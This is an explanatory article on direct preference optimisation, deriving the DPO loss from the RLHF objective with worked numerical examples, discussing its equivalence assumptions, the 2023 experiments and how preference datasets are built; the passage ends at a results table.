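# Direct preference optimisation: training a language model on preferred and rejected responses after supervised fine-tuning

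## What preference training adds to supervised fine-tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used to turn raw language models into chat assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

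Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. DPO takes its objective and most of its vocabulary from RLHF, and both methods are meant to address the limits of imitation.

### Probability and imitation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so practitioners add up logarithms instead:

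log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π stands for the model, y_t for the token at position t and y_<t for the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.10, the product of the three. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which sum to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.10. Real responses are far less probable. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a log-probability of about −71, or roughly one chance in 10³¹. The absolute figure therefore means little except when comparing two responses or two models. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

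SFT takes a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, and trains it on prompts paired with good responses. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the example response, averaged over the dataset:

L_SFT = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

The subscript θ marks the parameters being trained, and E denotes an average. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert explains that trainers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. He estimates that a specialised model needs as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, and advises developers to test how well SFT works alone before they add anything else.

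The supervised fine-tuning loss has no term for a bad response. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that cross-entropy maximises the likelihood of the observed data without accounting for other plausible responses. Token probabilities sum to one at each step, so raising the probability of the example's token lowers the total probability of the others. But the loss pushes each alternative down in proportion to its current probability, so a sound paraphrase and a factual error that start out equally likely are pushed down equally.

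In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model, on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. During training, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies both rose, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Part of that rise is harmless, because all the replies come from dialogues and the model was learning to write dialogue. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, since OPT-350M is tiny by current standards. However, the supervised fine-tuning loss has no penalty for rejected replies at any model size.

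Selecting examples carefully reduces the problem, and Hong and colleagues cite work that produced good assistants from small, heavily filtered SFT datasets. But filtering only controls what the model copies and gives no information about the mistakes the model itself is likely to make. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to recognise but should not assert in half of its answers. They also note that people's relative judgements of two responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

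### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response attributes the colour to how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Both are fluent, and a model could plausibly produce either after SFT.

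RLHF converts such pairs into numbers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952. The model assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_w − r_l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)))

Suppose the Rayleigh answer has a score of 2 and the vague one a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 judges in 100 would pick the Rayleigh answer. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference. A difference of 3 would raise the figure to 95 in 100.

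Representing people's preferences with a single score for each response is a fairly rough approximation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course argues that the preferences RLHF relies on satisfy almost none of these axioms. People's preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. On complex material, people can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

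A reward model learns the scores from data. Its builders take a language model, often the SFT model itself, and add an output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. They then train it to minimise

L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the pairs. If the reward model scores the two sky answers correctly at 2 and 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Trainers typically stop after one pass over the data, since reward models overfit easily.

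### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy, written π_θ. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it saw in training, so a policy that moves too far can collect high scores for poor responses. RLHF therefore measures the policy against a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

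KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y sampled from π_θ

To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the policy's log-probability minus the reference's. In a simplified example, the two sky answers are the only possible responses. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy now gives 0.9 to the better and 0.1 to the worse. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The order of the models also matters, because exchanging their roles gives 0.51.

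The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus this divergence, weighted by a coefficient β:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In the example, the reference has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty, while the shifted policy has an average reward of 1.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, so the shifted policy's total is 1.86, well above the reference's 1.5. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74 and the total falls to 1.16, so a shift this large is worse than none. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

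### What PPO has to run

In 2023 the standard algorithm for maximising this objective was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly, because the reward depends on sampled tokens and no gradient passes through the sampling. In PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty. A fourth network, the critic, estimates the expected reward so that the update can favour tokens that led to a higher one. PPO limits the size of each update, then repeats the process with new responses.

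PPO needs all four models available at once and trains two of them. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put its memory use at over three times that of SFT. They estimated that Llama 7B, a mid-sized open model of the time, would need about 220 GB on hardware with 80 GB per processor, and they left full PPO out of their experiments because of the resources it required. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a lower multiple, with some 40 bytes per parameter for PPO, 18 for SFT and 20 for DPO. The ratio depends on what is counted. Activations, the intermediate results of the computation, made up nearly half of the 220 GB.

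Engineers found ways round the memory problem fairly soon. *Efficient RLHF* brought PPO's memory use below that of SFT by training small adapter weights instead of whole models. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, with one full model in memory and the other three reduced to adapters and output layers. Instability was harder to fix. Santacroce and colleagues call PPO's results highly inconsistent, and on questions from Stack Exchange their policies often learned to repeat their answers, even with a reference model. When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, and most models that their makers called aligned had only gone through SFT.

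Memory use has since become a weaker argument against reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, does not use a critic, and the survey's estimate of its memory use is 20 bytes per parameter, the same as for DPO. However, GRPO has to sample several responses to every prompt, which basic DPO avoids.

### The order of the stages

Classic RLHF starts from an SFT model, collects preference pairs, fits a reward model and then runs PPO. DPO also uses preference pairs, but replaces the last two steps with a single loss computed directly from the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. As in RLHF, the SFT model is both the starting point and the reference.

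Another training stage can follow preference training. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, follows SFT and preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to Lambert, the recipe uses roughly a million prompts for SFT, about a million for preference training, with some overlap, and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers have since scaled up the reinforcement learning stage.

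### Measuring the result

Most claims that a preference method works rest on a win rate. The evaluator gives the same prompts to the new model and a baseline, and a judge picks the better response to each. The judge is now usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge returns a probability that the new model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent.

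A win rate can only be interpreted relative to its baseline. Hong and colleagues report that after SFT, Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 48 per cent of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but only 0.1 per cent against GPT-4.

Some of the apparent gain in quality from preference training could come from longer outputs. When Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 compare methods on a summarisation task, the adapter version of PPO had a win rate of 55 per cent, against 46 for SFT. The PPO summaries also recovered more of the human-written reference summaries but matched them less precisely, which the researchers thought might be because the PPO summaries were longer.

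Dubois and colleagues tested how far length alone can move the score. They asked the baseline model itself to be concise or to be detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(win) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two responses, and its effect levels off as the difference grows. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the regression, then recomputing the average, gives the length-controlled win rate. This estimates what the model's win rate would have been if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

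The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. It helped less with other models. An earlier version of GPT-4 still scored 21.6 per cent with the concise prompt and 33.8 per cent with the detailed one, a gap almost as wide in percentage points as before, although some of it may exist because the short answers really were worse. The correlation with model rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in the comparison, that increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The length-controlled figure is the better one to quote, but it corrects only for length, and lists and the order of the responses also affect AI judges' verdicts.

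Benchmarks with checkable answers do not need a judge. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, mark a multiple-choice question or run generated code against tests. Dubois and colleagues consider closed-ended tests easy to run and to trust. However, there is no answer key for tone or clarity of explanation, two of the things preference training aims to improve. Hong and colleagues therefore report AlpacaEval win rates alongside scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.

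## The DPO loss, derived and worked through with numbers

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives, for any reward function, the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model to obtain the DPO loss.

### The best policy for a given reward

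For a single prompt x, writing the KL divergence as an average turns the RLHF objective into

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y sampled from π

Dividing by β and changing the sign gives a minimisation with the same solution. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), everything then fits inside one logarithm:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the denominator, which is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. However, the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Its sum is the partition function:

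Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution. The objective becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, so only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

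In the example of the two sky answers, the rewards were 2 and 1, and the reference gave each answer a probability of 0.5. At β = 2, the factors are 2.72 and 1.65, Z is 2.18, and the best policy gives the Rayleigh answer 0.62 and the vague one 0.38. Its reward minus penalty is 1.56, compared with 1.5 for the unchanged reference and 1.16 for the policy that moved to 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the Rayleigh answer more than 0.9999.

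Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens.

### The reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

We can check this with the sky example. At β = 2, β times the log-ratio is 0.44 for the Rayleigh answer and −0.56 for the vague one, and β log Z is 1.56. Adding β log Z to each gives 2 and 1, the original rewards.

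The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The sum over 10⁹⁴⁰ responses cancels in the difference. In the example, the difference is 0.44 + 0.56 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, the same prediction as before.

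β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward, and the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards in this form loses nothing, provided the reference gives every response some probability. Any reward function has exactly one counterpart in this form, which differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The derivation also works for rankings of several responses, using the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry.

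The term β log Z(x) also helps explain why PPO needs a critic. Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting it from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged but reduces the variance of the gradient. PPO has to estimate a correction of this kind with a learned network, which can be difficult to train.

### The loss and one worked pair

The best policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely:

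L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The average runs over the preference pairs. The loss is the same as the reward model's loss in classic RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of the scores. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. Computing the loss requires no sampling, and the loss is differentiable.

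Suppose the reference model assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected response is about seven times as probable. Let β be 0.1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whichever response is more probable under the reference.

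Later in training, the policy's log-probabilities are −39 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one. The log-ratios are 1 and −4, so the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.4 and the margin is 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the loss is 0.474. The chosen response is now about 20 times as probable as the rejected one. The table adds three other states the policy could reach from the same reference. Its last column gives the weight, which scales the pair's contribution to the gradient.

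| Policy log-probability (chosen, rejected) | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −38 (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −39.5, −38.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| −39, −42 | 1, −4 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −45, −48 | −5, −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −43, −36 | −3, 2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

When the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −39.5 and −38.5, the loss has fallen, although the rejected response is still more probable. At −45 and −48 the loss is the same as at −39 and −42, but both responses are much less probable than they were at the start. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement.

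The example also shows how β limits drift. The margin has to be about 3 for the model to predict that 95 judges in 100 would pick the chosen response. This takes a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 3 at β = 1. A policy trained with a high β can therefore fit the preferences while staying close to the reference. Lambert describes the resulting KL distance as static, because the dataset and β determine it. Online reinforcement learning instead measures the KL penalty on fresh samples, and some implementations adjust its strength during training.

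If many people judged the same pair and 73 per cent picked the chosen response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling however large the margin gets. IPO, a later variant, was designed to address this problem.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), where u is the margin. The reference model is frozen, so its terms disappear on differentiation. What remains is

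∇L_DPO = −β · E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. A gradient descent step moves against this gradient. The expression in the inner brackets pushes towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor in front of it, σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), is the weight. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to a judge picking the rejected response.

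A pair that the implicit rewards rank wrongly has a weight above 0.5. In the worked pair, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.378 as the margin grows, and at a margin of 5 it would be 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are still in the wrong order. The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but without the weight. The resulting model answered summarisation prompts with long runs of the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training can always lower the loss further by making the rejected text less likely.

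### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. The derivation supports this if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover the possible responses, the policy can represent the best distribution, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly proves that both methods reach the optimal policy given unlimited data, exact optimisation and sufficiently expressive reward and policy models.

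The Bradley-Terry assumption does little to distinguish DPO from training with a standard reward model, because both rely on it. People with circular preferences violate it, as do groups of annotators who disagree with one another. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that identifying the mix of preferences in such a group requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

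The assumption about the policy affects DPO more. Deriving the formula for π* requires a policy that can assign any probability to any response independently of the rest. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that because of this, DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, perfectly clean preference data.

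Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and θ starts at 0, where all three are equal. Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1. The data correctly favour the response worth 2, so DPO raises θ to make it more likely, but this also makes the response worth 3 less likely. At β = 10, θ settles near 0.1 and the probabilities become 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ instead, because it evaluates the policy on all three responses.

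A one-parameter policy with such lopsided data is an extreme case, and the example does not show how often large models have this problem. It does show that clean labels are not enough, and that the result can depend on which pairs the dataset contains. Gopalan and colleagues also report that a corrected version of the loss consistently outperformed DPO on held-out human preferences.

Full optimisation matters because, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. The loss does not enforce the constraint during training. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the derivation does not guarantee anything about the resulting policy.

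Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add a condition on the reference model. They argue that the equivalence holds only if, for every pair,

log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) > −(r_w − r_l) / β

In the worked pair the left-hand side is −2 and β is 0.1, so the best RLHF policy makes the chosen response more probable only if its true reward is more than 0.2 above that of the rejected response. With a gap that large, more than 55 judges in 100 would pick the chosen response. If the gap were only 0.1, the best RLHF policy would make the rejected response more probable, as in the table's second row. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases, because DPO optimises only for improvement relative to the reference.

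That conclusion seems too strong. The formula linking reward and policy holds whichever response the reference favours, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also ranks the responses wrongly in these cases. It is easier to accept their practical warning that a policy can lower the loss on a pair while still giving the rejected response more probability, and that the gradient weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. In the worked pair the weakening hardly matters, because the weight is still 0.45 when the two responses become equally probable. If the reference gap were −60, the margin would have to reach 6 before they became equally probable, and the weight would then be about 0.002. Gaps of that size can arise when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, although the raw probabilities then mostly reflect length.

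### Three responses and one comparison

The coverage assumption is the easiest to break, and a case with three responses is enough to show how. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data compare only A and B, and A is the chosen response. Consider two policies:

| | A | B | C | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL from the reference |
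|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.585 | 0.36 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 1.15 |

Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same margin and the same loss. However, Policy 2 has moved most of its probability to C, a response that nobody judged. Its KL divergence is three times as large, but this does not affect the loss because C never appears in the data.

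RLHF would train a reward model on the same comparison, and that model's score for C would be a guess. Suppose it scores A 0.23 above B, matching the margin of both policies, and gives C the same score as B. At β = 0.1 the best policy is then (0.87, 0.09, 0.04), and its reward minus penalty is 0.153. Policy 1 comes close with 0.148, but Policy 2 scores −0.092, well below the reference policy's 0.092. RLHF would also go wrong if the score for C were bad enough, since a reward model that placed C 0.29 above A would make Policy 2 the optimum. But once the reward model has scored C, the RLHF objective has a single best policy, whereas the DPO loss does not determine C's probability.

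Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced an argument of this kind in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They prove that every policy PPO can find from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In their example the reference gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, a case that the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues excludes, whereas the version above does not depend on a zero probability.

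Where training ends up depends on how the policy generalises. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent from the reference would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. It would reach the tenfold ratio at about (0.79, 0.08, 0.13), very near Policy 1. A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so C's probability can rise or fall. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. PPO kept responses missing from the data at low probabilities, even though its reward model had also overrated some of them.

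Sharing parameters can also help. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple linear policy for which the best response is missing from the training data. DPO can still make that response more likely while making both of the responses in the data less likely.

Song and colleagues also state how much coverage each method needs. For DPO, they require the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) to stay below some constant C for every policy and every response. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C times the square root of its average squared reward error. RLHF has a bound of the same form, but its constant only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. The RLHF guarantee is therefore never weaker and can be much stronger. They add that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes an implicit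 reward that is exactly right for every prompt and response, which supervised learning cannot achieve.

These guarantees assume that the pairs come from the reference model. In the three-response case, about a third of such pairs would compare C with A or B, and enough of them would determine C's probability. Real prompts have far too many possible responses for any dataset to determine every response's probability this way.

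An experiment by Song and colleagues gives some support to the claim that DPO does not control the divergence well. They added a KL penalty to the DPO loss, measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, and trained models on Reddit summaries with and without the penalty. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44 to 50.5 per cent.

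### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. The results are mainly of historical interest, since DPO did less well in later comparisons with carefully tuned PPO.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of IMDb reviews. After SFT, the researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which produced six pairs per prompt. The classifier also provided the true reward, so they could measure exactly the trade-off between reward and KL divergence in the RLHF objective. They carried out 22 training runs across several methods, varying β for DPO and the KL target for PPO, and recorded the average reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

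DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO used the classifier itself instead of a learned reward model. The two methods share an objective, so this suggests that PPO was optimising it poorly. The result is good evidence about optimisation on a narrow task with noise-free labels, but that task is much simpler than being a helpful assistant.

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and existing human comparisons between summaries. Training started from an SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO about 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures PPO's results fell as low as the base model's, while DPO's fell less.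 The researchers had barely tuned β. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not improve results significantly.

The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B, another open model, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. No suitable SFT model existed, so Pythia was first fine-tuned on the chosen replies, and the result served as the reference. GPT-4 then compared each method's outputs with the chosen replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those replies. It roughly matched the much more compute-intensive method of sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

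The dialogue experiment is a weak comparison with PPO. The researchers could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the Pythia base model, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

To test transfer, the models trained to summarise Reddit posts were given news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries supplied with the articles in 36 per cent of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31 per cent at temperature 0.25. PPO's won 26 and 23 per cent. Both methods lost most of their comparisons, but DPO did better than PPO with less data, since PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

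Nearly all of these win rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, which the researchers checked with 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. The volunteers compared summaries from several methods with PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0. They preferred the DPO summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, in 58 per cent of 272 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

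GPT-4's choice in the same comparison depended on its prompt. When asked which summary better covered the important points, it picked DPO 47 per cent of the time, which would have made PPO the winner. When the prompt also asked for concision, the figure rose to 54 per cent. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, they said, GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers on 67 per cent of individual judgements, and the volunteers agreed with one another on 65 per cent. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as another volunteer on this comparison, though the volunteers often disagreed.

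GPT-4 also made obvious mistakes. When a user in one dialogue asked for the sum of 7 and 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen reply was 11, which GPT-4 picked and called accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on much larger models, and whether a slight decline late in the dialogue training was a sign of over-optimisation. Wider adoption took several months. According to Lambert, practitioners needed until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings, and the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much more work on DPO.

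## Building the dataset: which models write the chosen and rejected responses

Basic DPO uses a dataset fixed before training starts, so the pairs have to contain everything the model is to learn about good and bad responses. The developer chooses the prompts, how many to use, and which models write the two responses to each. The choice of models has received the most study, and it can change the trained model's behaviour in ways that nobody would notice from reading the pairs.

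### Ways to make a pair

One approach collects responses from a pool of models and lets an AI judge pick from them. Tülu 3 used 22 models to answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The scoring alone cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

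A cheaper approach uses two models and no judge. The stronger model writes every chosen response and the weaker one writes every rejected response. Some pairs will be mislabelled, because the weaker model occasionally gives the better answer.

A third approach is to correct a single response, using the original as the rejected response and the corrected version as the chosen one. The two texts are identical up to the first edit, so their token log-probabilities up to that point are equal and cancel in the DPO margin. The training signal comes only from the edit and the text after it. The drawback is that a person or model must be able to make the correction. Geng and colleagues suggest lightly editing weak responses by hand or deliberately damaging good ones, but they did not test either method.

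### The delta learning hypothesis

The usual advice is to make the chosen response as good as possible. Geng and colleagues argue that the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, matters more. Their formal statement uses a utility μ(x, y), which can be any measure of how good response y is for prompt x. They propose that natural preference pairs exist, with μ(x, y_w) > μ(x, y_l), that meet two conditions:

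1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it does not help, or does harm.
2. Preference training on the pair nevertheless improves the model beyond μ(x, y_w).

This only claims that such pairs exist. It does not imply that every gap in quality is useful.

The clearest example, from slides by Geng and Lambert (2026) in *Research in the Wild*, uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, which solves 76.0 per cent of the problems. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models wrote the training responses. The 3-billion-parameter model (3B) solves 75.7 per cent of the problems, and the 1-billion-parameter model (1B) solves 44.4 per cent. SFT on the 3B model's responses lowered the student's score to 70.3 per cent, and SFT on the 1B model's responses lowered it to 46.4 per cent.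 DPO with the 3B responses as chosen and the 1B responses as rejected raised the student's score from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent.

In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one increased it to 81.1, and reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original. The results support the hypothesis, but they also show that DPO can push a trait too far, as the model that averaged 81 headings had turned almost every word into a heading. Preference pairs train the model to do more of something without setting a limit, which is fine for correct arithmetic but not for headings or length.

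In a third experiment, the student never saw a chosen response better than its own. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 50,000 prompts. Its answers were used as the chosen responses, and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the student's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The order of these results fits the hypothesis, but the 0.4-point gain is small, and about half of it comes from one benchmark, IFEval.

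### A small model over a smaller one

Geng and colleagues then tried replacing all the responses in the Tülu 3 preference data. They kept the prompts, removed duplicates and had one small model write all 264,806 chosen responses. The next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected ones. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, producing the responses took about 6 per cent of the computation used for the original data. The table shows the results for Tülu-3-8B-SFT; the average is over 11 benchmarks.

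| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Student's GSM8K | Student's IFEval | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 76.0 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 63.4 |
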